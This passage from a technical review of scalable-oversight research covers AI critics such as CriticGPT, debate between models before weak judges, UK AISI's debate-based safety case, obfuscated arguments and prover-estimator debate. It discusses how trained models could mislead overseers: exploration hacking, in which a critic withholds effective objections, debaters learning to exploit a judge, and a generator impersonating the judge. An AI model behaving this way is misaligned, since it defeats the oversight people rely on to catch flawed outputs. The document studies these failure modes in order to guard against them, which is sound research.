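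In an appendix labelled highly speculative, the researchers warned about using critiqueability as a training target. If the generator can write both good and bad outputs, and the critic cannot explain what is wrong with some of the bad ones, the reward does not discourage those. The researchers expected optimisation to then produce outputs that look good to people but are not. They proposed training the critic until it was at least as capable as the generator (C ≥ G). They considered closing the CD gap more ambitious and more valuable, because the model could then explain to people why each poor output is poor.

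The same appendix gives a reason to prefer critiques to people's direct verdicts. If a common security vulnerability hasn't been discovered yet, human reviewers will label code that contains it as safe, and a discriminator trained on their labels will learn to do the same. But a critic could point out the vulnerability, and the reviewers might be able to confirm it once they know where to look.

Two small tests gave less encouraging results. In one, the researchers tried to tell honest summaries from deliberately misleading ones by having the model write several critiques of each and score the most helpful one. Accuracy rose with more critiques but levelled off below what the critiqueability score alone achieved. The researchers suspected that the helpfulness score favoured minor complaints over serious ones. In the other test, they used critiques to choose among two, four or eight summaries.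 Choosing among eight may have given worse results than choosing among four, although the data were noisy.

### CriticGPT and its false alarms

Summaries are fairly easy to check, and the critics in the 2022 study only imitated people. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train a critic called CriticGPT, which they tested on code from ChatGPT's training data. To obtain code with known flaws, they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug as if they had found it in a review. The contractors were also supposed to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. They then ranked several critiques of the altered program, and the researchers used these rankings as the human feedback for CriticGPT's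 training.

Critics trained only on unaltered programs did much worse, probably because contractors agreed less about which critique was better when they had no known bug for reference. Anyone who trains a critic on tasks that people cannot check will also lack such a reference.

CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each example. Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques of the programs with inserted bugs to human ones more than 80 percent of the time. For errors that ChatGPT had made itself, they preferred the model-written critiques 63 percent of the time. The contractors had a description of the known bug when they compared critiques. A judge in ordinary training would not have one, and so would have a harder job.

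The researchers also ran CriticGPT on answers, mostly not code, that a contractor had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT claimed to find a problem, a second contractor reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24 percent of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When second contractors rated "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly poor ratings only 6 percent of the time. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the 24 percent covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged.

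CriticGPT also invented bugs and complained about trivial matters much more often than human reviewers did. Critiques that made more claims were more likely to include both the real bug and a false one. The researchers could adjust this balance by drawing 28 samples in a search for each critique and selecting by the reward model's score plus a bonus for each passage criticised. A larger bonus favoured longer critiques, which missed fewer bugs but invented more. The researchers did not know which balance would be best for training a generator, because finding out would have required a separate round of data collection and training for each setting. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone, and their critiques contained fewer invented ones.

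The programs in these tests were short, and each comment referred to a quoted passage. A bug that depends on many lines in several files may be harder to demonstrate, and the study did not examine such bugs.

### Sorting real objections from spurious ones

False alarms do little harm if the judge rejects them. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), debate between stronger models gave mixed results compared with letting a weak judge answer directly, unless the debaters had information the judge lacked. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tried to identify when a critic helps.

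In the experiments, the generator solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a critic, which was the same model with a different prompt, said whether it agreed with the solution and why. Both then made further speeches, and a weaker model from the same family judged whether the solution was correct. The study compared this setup with "consultancy", in which the generator defended its solution without a critic. The study did not train any of the models.

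The main measure was macro-F1, the average of the judge's F1 scores for correct and incorrect answers. Each F1 score combines precision (how often the judge is right when it assigns that label) with recall (what share of the answers in that class it identifies). Macro-F1 penalises a judge that approves everything. If 60.8 percent of solutions are correct, such a judge has an accuracy of 60.8 percent but a macro-F1 of only 0.378.

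The critic raised macro-F1 by 14.0, 14.0 and 15.7 points in three of the five model pairings and made no significant difference in the other two. The gain for Qwen models on code shrank from 14.0 to 7.3 points when the judge received a simpler prompt. Most of the improvement in these three pairings came from a drop of 7.3 to 10.0 points in the rate at which the judge endorsed wrong solutions. It rejected correct solutions about as often as before. Later rebuttals added nothing measurable to the gain from the critic's first statement.

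Elasky and colleagues found two conditions that separated the three pairings with a gain from the two without. The critic had to classify solutions better than the judge did from the solution alone, and the judge had to check the critic's claims instead of summarising them. In the two pairings without a gain, the critic was not clearly better than the judge, and the judges did less checking once a critic was present. With gpt-oss models, the judge did some checking of its own in 82 percent of its correct verdicts under consultancy, but in only 31 percent under debate. In the three successful pairings, the judges checked in at least 91 percent of their correct verdicts under debate. Because there were only five pairings, the two conditions are a hypothesis that fits the data.

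A revised account, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), adds three pairings on mathematics and reports a gain over consultancy in five of the eight pairings now covered. It also gives scores for a judge who sees only the solution, which is the more relevant comparison for a developer deciding whether to add a critic.

| Task | Generator and critic / judge | Solution and defence | Full debate | Solution only | Solution and one critique |
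|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.766 | 0.906 | 0.719 | 0.896 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.615 | 0.773 | 0.621 | 0.761 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.692 | 0.833 | 0.661 | 0.846 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.777 | 0.791 | 0.789 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.741 | 0.739 | 0.729 | 0.752 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.535 | 0.690 | 0.641 | 0.709 |
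| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.682 | 0.746 | 0.750 | 0.727 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.541 | 0.575 | 0.625 | 0.625 |

For gpt-oss on mathematics, debate beat consultancy only because the generator's defence misled the judge in consultancy. The judge did just as well with the solution alone as with debate. Compared with showing the judge only the solution, adding a single critique brought a sizeable gain in four of the eight pairings.

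The revised account also casts doubt on how much the judges checked. In the larger Qwen pairing on code, one of the pairings that gained, the judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Elasky and colleagues concluded that the judge was probably "just rubber stamping" the critic's view. Some of the drop would have happened anyway, because critics tend to be wrong on harder questions. Still, if a judge mostly follows the critic, it adds little to the accuracy of the reward, and P3 holds only as far as the critic is right.

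A commenter on the revised post raised two objections, one of which was that macro-F1 might favour debate because judges in consultancy say "correct" more often. The researchers replied that plain accuracy rose by 10.8, 10.9 and 7.6 points in the three original pairings that gained, and that all five gains remained when measured with Youden's J. This measure adds the rate at which the judge accepts correct solutions to the rate at which it rejects wrong ones, then subtracts 1 so that guessing scores zero.

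The other objection was that the critic had no reason to mislead, which made the setup more like assisted grading than debate. The researchers accepted that their version was not adversarial. In the typical training game, by contrast, the critic earns 1 − r, so it gains from any objection that lowers the judge's score, even a spurious one, and can learn to hack the judge.

### Critiques of critiques

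If a judge cannot tell whether an objection is sound, another critic could examine it. This helps only if judging becomes easier at each level. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested the idea on 32 graduates, using 64 multiple-choice questions in each of five subjects. Some participants answered a question directly. To write a critique, a participant read two of these answers and gave a reasoned answer to the question. To write a critique of critiques, a participant also read two of those critiques before answering.

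In mathematics, accuracy rose from 66.3 percent for direct answers to 82.5 percent for critiques and 90.6 percent for critiques of critiques. Each higher level also uses more people's work, since one critique of critiques first needs two answers and two critiques. The researchers therefore compared critiques of critiques with majority votes that took about the same total effort. Voting on direct answers gave 81.8 percent and voting on critiques gave 86.6 percent, so much of the improvement came from the extra effort. On an English reading test, critiques of critiques scored 60.9 percent, about the same as the 60.8 percent from a vote among critiques.

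The results were less consistent when people reviewed the work of AI models. On harder mathematics questions, participants scored 43.8 percent alone, 68.8 percent when they reviewed answers by the model Qwen2.5-72B, and 70.3 percent when they reviewed its critiques of those answers. Their accuracy fell to 65.6 percent when they reviewed critiques of the critiques. This extra level lowered accuracy in three of the four combinations of model and subject.

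Models gained little from criticising their own critiques. Qwen2.5-14B reached the correct answer 55.5 percent of the time when it reviewed one correct and one incorrect answer, but only 1.1 percent of the time when both were incorrect. If every critic at one level shares a mistake, the next level seems unlikely to correct it. These models were small by current standards, and newer ones may do better. As in the study by Elasky and colleagues, nobody in these experiments had anything to gain from a misleading critique, so they provide little evidence about whether a judge can settle a dispute when one side benefits from confusing it.

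### Reaching the intended equilibrium

Reinforcement learning can reinforce only what a model tries. Suppose one particular objection would defeat a certain kind of flawed proof, but the critic produces it only once in a million attempts. In 10,000 attempts, the critic has about a 1 percent chance of producing it. Training may then stabilize with the generator writing flawed proofs and the critic raising its usual, ineffective objections. This is a local equilibrium, in which neither model can gain from a small change of strategy, rather than a global one, in which neither can gain from any change. The reward is equally steady in both, so a developer cannot tell them apart by watching it.

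UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, set out what a developer would have to show in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025). A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. In this one, an AI company uses a model trained by debate to do AI research inside an isolated data centre. The sketch has four main claims:

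1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
2. In any such equilibrium, the model makes mistakes in at most a small fraction ε of cases.
3. The error rate stays below ε during use, because training continues.
4. Mistakes at that rate cannot cause unacceptable outcomes.

P4 corresponds to the first claim. The fourth claim lets the sketch tolerate some flawed outputs. If ε is 1 percent and the model takes 1,000 actions, it makes up to ten mistakes on average. The sketch assumes each mistake is as harmful as possible, so the argument works only where serious damage takes many more than ten bad actions.

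UK AISI considers exploration hacking the main threat to the first claim. A model does this when it avoids strategies that would earn a high reward, so that training does not reinforce them. For example, a critic might never use an effective counterargument, so that people do not learn about it. Since the same model acts as generator and critic in this sketch, the critic may share the generator's reasons for holding back.

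An exploration guarantee is evidence that the models are not giving up substantial reward by leaving strategies untried. The sketch lists several ways in which a developer might obtain one:

- sample many outputs from a trusted model, keep the best, and use the result to estimate how much reward further exploration should bring;
- train another model to predict the returns from exploration, and use it to check whether good options remain;
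- hold the generator fixed, continue to train the critic, and see whether the generator's reward falls;
- use interpretability methods, which examine a model's internal workings, to predict whether training stopped because it had reached equilibrium.

If the generator's reward falls in the third test, the earlier critic was missing objections. If it does not fall, the equilibrium may be real, or the critic may still be holding back. UK AISI knew of no robust way to obtain exploration guarantees and called this a major gap in its argument.

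Training can also fail to reach the right equilibrium without any strategic behaviour. It may get stuck in a poor local solution, or the critic may have learned from many examples to recognise a flaw that it cannot explain step by step. The sketch's evidence that training can find the right equilibrium in a realistic time is weak, because it comes from a mathematical result about much simpler games, whose strategies fit in a table.

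More exploration also makes the models more likely to find the judge's weaknesses. UK AISI expects a judge's random mistakes to average out over training, but systematic ones, such as a weakness for emotional appeals, do not. P4 therefore supports the argument only when P3 holds. Otherwise, more exploration may make the result worse.

### What the judge's criterion leaves out

Even a perfect critic and judge can approve an output that the developers would not want if the criterion omits something. For example, the AI-written change that would have damaged how users view their mail did fix the problem it was meant to fix, so a judge who checked only for that fix would have been right to accept it.

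A criterion is also hard to complete when people's preferences conflict, as in the Condorcet example. Saunders and colleagues point out that other questions are hard to settle through criticism because judging the objection is as hard as judging the answer. For example, an objection to a plan to address climate change may depend on a complex economic forecast, and evaluating that forecast may require further predictions about the climate.

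UK AISI avoids part of this difficulty by limiting its sketch to questions about AI research that involve no value judgments. It defines honesty as giving correct answers, and leaves open how far honest answers lead to research that serves people's aims. To exclude vacuous papers, it suggests that the final check on a research paper should cover whether the paper is informative as well as whether it contains untrue claims. It acknowledges that misleading statements that are not strictly false could still get through.

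Criticism can reveal that a criterion is wrong. While running debates on the programming benchmark BigCodeBench, Elasky and colleagues noticed from the transcripts that some tests did not match the written description of the task. They audited the mismatches and produced a revised version of the benchmark. A training run would have kept rewarding programs for passing the wrong tests until someone corrected the tests.

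## Obfuscated arguments and a proposed remedy

Premise P1, that the critic finds a flaw if there is one, can fail because of obfuscation. Researchers use this word for at least four things. First, an author may know about a flaw and hide it. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the example of Robert Moses, who wrote New York State laws that gave him enormous power without the legislators who sponsored and passed them realising it. Second, the author may be unable to locate the flaw. In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) describe a code change that puts all the logic for a task into one giant function, which probably has many bugs, though even the programmer may not know where they are. Third, writing may be hard to follow, whether or not it contains a mistake. Fourth, a flaw may be easy to see, but the author persuades the judge not to act on it. In the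 experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the generator did this by impersonating the judge.

A clearer rewrite helps with difficult prose, a more careful judge helps against persuasion, and a critic that knows what the author knows can expose a hidden flaw. None of these remedies helps against an obfuscated argument in the strict sense, which is a long argument with a fatal error that neither the author nor the critic can locate.

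### Debates about physics

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described testing the debate proposal with people in all the roles. The debaters argued about physics problems, with one side defending a wrong answer. The researchers recruited judges online and kept those who passed a short test of critical reasoning but got at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the judges would need the debate to settle the harder problems.

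The researchers found remedies for some of the dishonest debaters' tactics. Some debaters dodged questions, so the researchers required them to state explicit claims, and the debate then continued on one disputed claim. Others made ambiguous statements and later chose whichever meaning suited them. The researchers countered this with cross-examination, in which the opponent can question a copy of the debater saved at the moment of the statement. The copy does not know how the debate went afterwards, so it cannot change its meaning to fit. With human debaters, a teammate who had read only the earlier part of the debate stood in for the copy.

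Barnes and Christiano found no remedy for obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater could keep dividing the case for a wrong answer into smaller subclaims until any particular one was very probably true. The honest debater knew the conclusion was wrong but could not say where the argument failed. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, such an argument was possible for every physics question they were studying. They had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the errors, so it is unclear how often the tactic would work against a new opponent.

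The general recipe is for the debater to pick a subclaim that would support the wrong answer and has about a 50 percent chance of being true, then defend it with other subclaims chosen the same way. A version in formal logic shows how this spreads the possible error across the subclaims. Suppose F is false, and A is a statement that neither side can settle. The debater claims both "A" and "if A, then F". The second claim is false if A is true, and the first is false if A is false, so exactly one of them is false, but neither side can tell which.

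The debater can now use another unsettled statement B to split any claim P into "if B, then P" and "if 'if B, then P', then P". Both parts are true if P is true, and exactly one is false if P is false. Ten rounds of splitting turn a false claim into 1,024 claims, only one of which is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one.

### Proving that a number is prime

In an example from Barnes and Christiano, two debaters both know that an argument about primality is wrong, but neither can find the mistake. The example uses RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Suppose Alice, the generator, claims that this number, N, is prime.

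1. Bob, the critic, can quickly establish that she is wrong. If an odd number N is prime, dividing 2^(N−1) by N leaves a remainder of 1. For 15, the remainder of 2¹⁴ is 4, so 15 is not prime, although the calculation does not reveal the factors 3 and 5. The Miller–Rabin test, a more reliable relative of this check, works on numbers with hundreds of digits.
2. Alice divides the numbers from 2 to N − 1 into ten intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor of N. At most two of these ten claims are false, because N has only two such factors.
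3. Bob knows that at least one claim is false, but the debate requires him to pick one, and he has no idea which interval to choose.
4. Whichever he picks, Alice divides it into ten smaller intervals and makes the same claim about each. To follow a false claim all the way down, Bob would have to find a factor of N, and there is no known fast method of factoring such numbers.

The 2018 debate proposal's procedure for counting primes has the same weakness. It works in theory because Bob, the critic, has unlimited computing power, but a real critic has only about as much as the generator.

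Barnes and Christiano did not expect this example to defeat debate in practice. An honest debater could explain to the judge that factoring is known to be hard, while a proof of the primality test is comparatively easy to check, so a failure to find errors in that proof is evidence that it is correct. The judge had no similar basis for interpreting a failure to find errors in the physics arguments.

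### One false step in a thousand

Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, all of them necessary, and one is false. A critic that can check 20 steps, chosen at random, has a 2 percent chance of finding the false one. It would need to check 500 steps for an even chance. Suppose also that half of all such arguments are sound and half contain one false step. If the critic checks 20 steps and finds nothing wrong, the probability that the argument is flawed drops from 50 percent to 49.5 percent.

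The critic has a much better chance of finding an error in a more robust argument. If the conclusion fails only when at least 100 of the 1,000 steps are false, then 20 random checks on an argument for a false conclusion will find a false step about 88 percent of the time. The difficulty therefore arises only when an argument is long and a single error can ruin it.

Many sound arguments are also like this. Barnes and Christiano laid out partial honest arguments for two of the physics problems. With less than half of each argument expanded, there were already about 30 claims. On the final claim they disagreed about most, the honest side put the probability at about 100 percent and the dishonest side at 96 percent. If 30 claims each had an independent 96 percent chance of being true, the chance that all of them were true would be only 29 percent. To side with the honest debater, the judge often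 had to be at least 99 percent sure of a claim, which is probably too much to expect.

The judge therefore sees much the same debate whether or not the argument is sound. One debater says every step is very probably right, the other says there is probably a mistake somewhere, and almost every step anyone checks is correct. If the judge counts the critic's failure to find an error in the generator's favour, the obfuscated argument above wins 98 percent of the time. If the judge counts it against the generator, a dishonest critic can defeat any long and delicate proof by insisting it contains an error.

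The critic's failure to find an error would be informative if the judge knew that the critic could have found one, had it existed. Sometimes a debater knows this, but only from experience. Barnes gives the example of a physicist who has solved many problems and feels that a certain approach will get messy. Such a feeling is hard to convey to a layperson in a debate.

### Three replies and what they cost

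One reply is to leave these debates undecided. Barnes, commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, accepted that a judge could avoid false conclusions by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. But this also discards sound arguments, and training still has to assign a reward to an undecided debate. Suppose a win earns 1, a loss 0 and an undecided debate ½, and that clear arguments win exactly when they are right. If a generator gives its answer a 40 percent chance of being right, its expected reward is 0.4 for a clear argument and 0.5 for an obfuscated one. This creates an incentive to obfuscate whenever the generator puts that chance below half. Giving undecided debates no reward removes the incentive, but it also removes the reward for sound arguments that are long and delicate.

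Another reply puts the burden of proof on the generator. In the protocol from *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2024), Alice writes out her whole argument in steps that a person could judge, Bob points to a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Bob can check all 1,000 steps in the earlier example because each is easy for him to assess. The honest side needs little more computation than solving the problem directly, even if the dishonest side uses far more. The number of human judgments does not grow with the length of the argument.

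The drawback is that the whole argument must be written out. For a program, Alice would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer every plausible objection in advance. A model may also reach its answer through learned shortcuts that take very long to spell out. If it takes 1,000 steps, and each corresponds to 1,000 steps that a person could judge, the full argument has a million steps.

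Alice could write only her own 1,000 steps and then expand the one that Bob disputes, for 2,000 steps in all, but this again requires Bob to know which step to dispute. Barnes and Christiano note that without this shortcut, debate can settle only problems in the class MA, which are roughly those with a proof short enough to write out and check quickly, instead of everything in PSPACE.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers a way for Bob to challenge Alice's claim to know the answers to her subproblems. In the primality example, he could choose two primes, multiply them, and ask a fresh copy of Alice which interval contains a factor of the product. Bob knows the answer, so if the copy gets it wrong, Alice was presumably guessing about N too. This works only if Bob can produce solved problems that Alice cannot distinguish from the real ones. For some puzzles based on cryptographic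 hash functions, producing a solved example is as hard as solving one. The copy could also reply that it does not know, and the researchers had no general account of when such a reply should count against Alice.

The third reply is to allow debaters only arguments whose errors a critic could find. This too excludes some well-founded answers. Barnes and Christiano think experts are justified in being 90 percent confident far more often than they can write, in a reasonable time, a case that a layperson could verify step by step. An expert's case may rest on concepts learned from thousands of examples, and a model's knowledge may too. The restriction also needs a test that a judge or a program can apply. Prover-estimator debate supplies one by limiting how far small errors in the subclaims can change the conclusion.

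### How prover-estimator debate works

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed what the critic has to do. Bob no longer has to find the false subclaim. He is an estimator, and his only task is to say how likely each subclaim is to be true. Alice, the prover, does the rest:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives a probability that the true answer is yes.
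2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right, and breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim, given the answers to the earlier ones.
4. An agreed rule combines these into a probability for the main claim. If it differs from Bob's earlier figure in the direction Alice named, she gains. If it differs in the other direction, she loses.
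5. Alice picks one subclaim, which becomes the new main claim, and the debate returns to step 2.
6. At the bottom, the judge decides whether the remaining claim is true, and the verdict takes the place of the combined probability.

Count the levels down from d to 0. At level k, let pₖ be Bob's probability for the current claim and mₖ the probability that his estimates for its subclaims imply. Let aₖ be +1 if Alice says that pₖ is too low, −1 if she says it is too high, and 0 if she accepts it. Her average reward at that level is

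rᵏ × aₖ × (mₖ − pₖ),

where r is less than 1, so later rounds count for more and the judge's verdict counts most. Alice also receives an opening payment of r^(d+1) if a random draw, made with Bob's first probability, matches her answer. Bob loses whatever Alice gains.

Alice no longer gains anything from obfuscation. Suppose she defends a false conclusion with 1,000 subclaims, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. Bob knows that the conclusion is false, so he gives it a probability of zero. He gives each subclaim a probability of 99.9 percent and sets his conditional estimates so that exactly one subclaim is false. These figures are consistent, so Alice gains nothing by comparing them. If she picks a subclaim at random and says that Bob's figure is too low, she gains 0.001 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and loses 0.999 in the other. Her average gain is zero, as it is if she says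 "too high." She could do better only if she had some idea which subclaim was false.

Bob may not know that the conclusion is false. He needs only probabilities that Alice cannot, on average, tell apart from the truth. The proof uses a procedure that starts with arbitrary probabilities, looks for a way Alice could exploit their errors, adjusts the probabilities to prevent it, and repeats. The procedure ends after a limited number of corrections, but each correction uses the true answers, which nobody has during training. The proof therefore shows that Bob has a good strategy without showing how to find it.

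Bob also has to know roughly what Alice knows. A commenter asked what happens if Alice can find a flaw that Bob cannot, and Irving replied that the theory assumes two similar models with access to the same heuristics. A much stronger Alice could construct arguments that she can navigate but Bob cannot defend against.

### The stability condition

The method that protects Bob from an obfuscated argument also lets a dishonest Bob reject a sound one. If all 1,000 steps of a proof are true, he can still claim that exactly one is false and give each step a 99.9 percent chance of being true. He is then completely wrong about the theorem, but his estimate for each step is off by only 0.001, so Alice can win almost nothing by picking one. An honest Alice therefore needs an argument in which small errors about the subclaims cannot add up to a large error about the conclusion.

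Brown-Cohen and colleagues call such an argument stable. Let z₁, …, z_q be the true answers to the q subclaims, and f(z₁, …, z_q) the answer they imply for the main claim. Bob's estimates describe random answers Z₁, …, Z_q, which may depend on one another. In the form that the proofs use, the argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε,

P(Zᵢ ≠ zᵢ) ≤ ε for every i implies P(f(Z) ≠ f(z)) ≤ ρε.

If Bob is off by at most ε on every subclaim, he is off by at most ρε on the conclusion, so a small ρ means a stable argument. The smallest ρ for which this bound holds is called fractional block sensitivity in complexity theory.

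*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun et al., 2026) illustrates the condition with a claim that counts as true if most published papers on the subject support it. Suppose there are 99 papers. If 66 support the claim, at least 17 would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. Bob can deny the conclusion by saying that a random 17 of the 66 are wrong, but this puts him off by about a quarter (17/66) on each of the 66, so ρ is about 4. If only 50 of the 99 support the claim, one wrong paper changes the result, so Bob needs to be off by only 1/50 on each, and ρ is 50. For the 1,000-step proof, ρ is 1,000.

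With the stable argument, the rewards discourage Bob from lying. For example, in a debate with one level (d = 1), let ρ = 4 and r = 1/ρ = ¼, and let the true answer be yes. If Bob honestly says 100 percent, Alice gets only the opening reward of 1/16, or 0.0625. If he instead says 20 percent, her average opening reward falls to 0.0125. Alice then says his estimate is too low and lists the papers. If Bob gives accurate estimates for them, they imply 100 percent for the main claim, and Alice gets another ¼ × 0.8 = 0.2. If he distorts his estimates so that they imply 20 percent, stability means that at least one is off by 0.8/4 = 0.2 or more. Alice picks that one, and the judge's verdict on it earns her at least 0.2. Either way, her total is at least 0.2125, more than three times what she gets when Bob is honest.

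### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem has two parts. For the first, suppose that Alice can correctly answer every subclaim and that her argument is ρ-stable at each of d levels. She then has a strategy that earns, on average,

at least 1/ρ^(d+1)

against any Bob, however powerful. For the second part, let c be the share of questions that Alice answers correctly. Whatever strategy she uses, there is a Bob who limits her average reward to

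at most c/ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η can be as small as the designers like, although a smaller η requires more computation from Bob. Wrong answers therefore reduce what Alice can earn.

Together, the two bounds limit how often Alice is wrong after training. The result assumes that training reaches a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then makes his best reply. It also assumes that the share of questions on which her arguments aren't provable is at most δ, that the share on which they aren't stable is also at most δ, and that the remaining slack in Bob's play and in training is similarly small. Under these assumptions, the appendix bounds Alice's share of wrong answers at 5δ. If δ is 1 percent, she is wrong on fewer than 5 percent of questions.

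The second part of the theorem does not require stability, so a developer can use the protocol without knowing whether stable arguments exist. If none exist, an honest Alice may fail to earn her reward for a true answer, but a dishonest Alice still cannot profit from an obfuscated argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say stability is necessary for usefulness but not for safety.

The guaranteed rewards are small. With ρ = 4 and three levels, honest Alice is guaranteed only 1/256, although the reward in the last round alone can be as high as 1. Bob's effort may be a larger obstacle. The proof's upper bound on it contains the factor 4^q, where q is the number of subclaims at each level. This factor is about a million for 10 subclaims and about 4 × 10⁵⁹ for 99. A trained model might do well with much less effort than the bound allows. But stability tends to require many pieces of evidence, and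 Bob is guaranteed to be efficient only when there are few.

### How plausible stability is

People in some fields already look for stable arguments. Researchers who combine the results of many medical studies often drop each study in turn to see whether the conclusion changes. In software, many tests together can make a serious bug unlikely even if any one of them is unreliable.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that stable arguments exist if every judgment the argument needs has enough independent evidence behind it. Their construction takes a majority vote over the evidence, a method John von Neumann devised in the 1950s for building reliable machines from unreliable parts. Independence is essential. If three witnesses are each right 90 percent of the time and err independently, the majority is right 97.2 percent of the time, but if they all repeat the same source, it is right only 90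 percent of the time. The protocol does not check for independence, and the judge may be unable to. Without independence, safety is at risk too, because most of the evidence can share an error and support a false conclusion. For example, tests that a model wrote for its own code might easily share its misunderstanding of the task.

Barnes was impressed by the mathematics but did not think it should change many minds about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. In her comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, she wrote that the protocol does not solve the examples that first revealed the problem. She read stability as requiring the error in a claim to be smaller than the largest error among its subclaims, which rules out any proof that needs every step to be correct. The paper's main text does state this strict form. The version in the proofs lets errors grow by a factor of ρ, but this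 helps little with long proofs. With ρ = 1,000 and a single level, honest Alice's guaranteed reward is one millionth.

Barnes also allowed that stable arguments might be more common than her experiments suggested, since the honest debaters could perhaps have used more independent lines of evidence. Jacob Pfau, who worked on UK AISI's safety case, proposed measuring how common they are with questions such as whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another. Only the debaters, not the judge, would see the textbook's proof, and it is unclear what would count as independent evidence in that setting. The frequency of stable arguments matters for the safety case because *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* assumes a protocol free of obfuscated arguments and relies on stability to get one.

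### Replies and tests from 2026

In October 2026, Li and colleagues, including Brown-Cohen, published a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice now states whether each subclaim is true. Bob first calculates the sensitivity of her argument, and she loses immediately if it exceeds an agreed limit ρ. Otherwise he draws one subclaim at random, with probabilities that depend on the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If Alice is wrong about the main claim, Bob draws a subclaim she is wrong about with probability at least 1/ρ. Over d levels, he catches her with probability at least 1/ρᵈ.

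With ρ = 4 and three levels, each debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a wrong answer, so about 190 debates catch it 95 percent of the time. A full search with 99 subclaims at each level would cover almost a million final claims. Bob needs to know only how the conclusion depends on the subclaims, not which ones are doubtful. The guarantee holds for every question, whereas prover-estimator debate offers one only on average. Honesty is also each side's best policy whatever the other does, which should make training easier.

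Li and colleagues also proved a limit on protocols that can learn about the judge's opinions only by asking for verdicts on separate final questions. To be reliably right, such a protocol needs a number of verdicts proportional to ρᵈ, which is on the order of 1,000 for the 1,000-step proof. Better rules alone cannot get around this limit. The designers would have to use additional information, such as how the judge's answers to different questions are related.

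There is little evidence about whether real problems meet such conditions. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) describes and tests a protocol that relies on a robustness assumption. The test uses majority votes over partial views of images of handwritten digits. The researchers chose the 50 images so that the assumption would hold, and they say that this tells us nothing about arbitrary images or more complex problems. They also note that a verifier could estimate a simple majority by sampling the views directly, without a prover. The same applies to the 99 papers if the judge can assess a paper without help. Debate becomes useful when assessing each paper requires a further argument, which must then also be stable.

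In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) made what they describe as the first attempt to train language models in prover-estimator debate. They used Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on questions about long passages, and stronger models checked the final claims. The estimator did not become reliably better at assigning probabilities, and its accuracy stayed around 60 percent. The prover hardly changed during training, and its average reward was mostly negative or near zero. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave them all probabilities close to 50 percent.

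Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the game's incentives and what reinforcement learning can achieve, not only to the size of the models. Their evidence does not separate the two explanations. Models this small may be unable to break down a claim coherently whatever the rewards, and the researchers list model size, shallow debates and noisy verdicts among their limitations. They also trained the estimator directly on the checkers' verdicts instead of on the debate game's rewards. They did not set tasks with hidden flaws or measure obfuscation, so the experiment did not test the protocol's main claimed benefit.

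## Prover-verifier games

A proof that nobody can follow may survive criticism whether or not it is correct. Prover-verifier games aim for answers that are both correct and checkable. The generator, called the prover, must give a correct answer, and a weaker model, called the verifier, must be able to recognize that it is correct. If the verifier cannot distinguish a correct proof from a flawed one, it must either accept both, including the flawed one, or reject both, including the correct one. Vacuous answers also fail, because they are not correct.

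The verifier is a kind of judge, but it learns during training, unlike the fixed judge in the experiment by Kenton and colleagues. There is no critic to comment on the answers. The verifier improves because a prover keeps generating wrong answers designed to be accepted, and the verifier is then trained to reject them.

### Who commits first

Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, took the idea from interactive proofs, a part of complexity theory in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a limited but trustworthy verifier. Their problems have yes-or-no answers, and the prover always argues for yes. Let f(x) be the true answer to problem x (1 for yes, 0 for no), p(x) the prover's message, and v(x, p(x)) the verifier's verdict. The verifier should have two properties:

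- Completeness: there is a prover p for which v(x, p(x)) = f(x) on every problem x.
- Soundness: for every prover p and every problem x, v(x, p(x)) = 1 only if f(x) = 1.

A verifier that always answers no is sound but useless, so the definition needs both.

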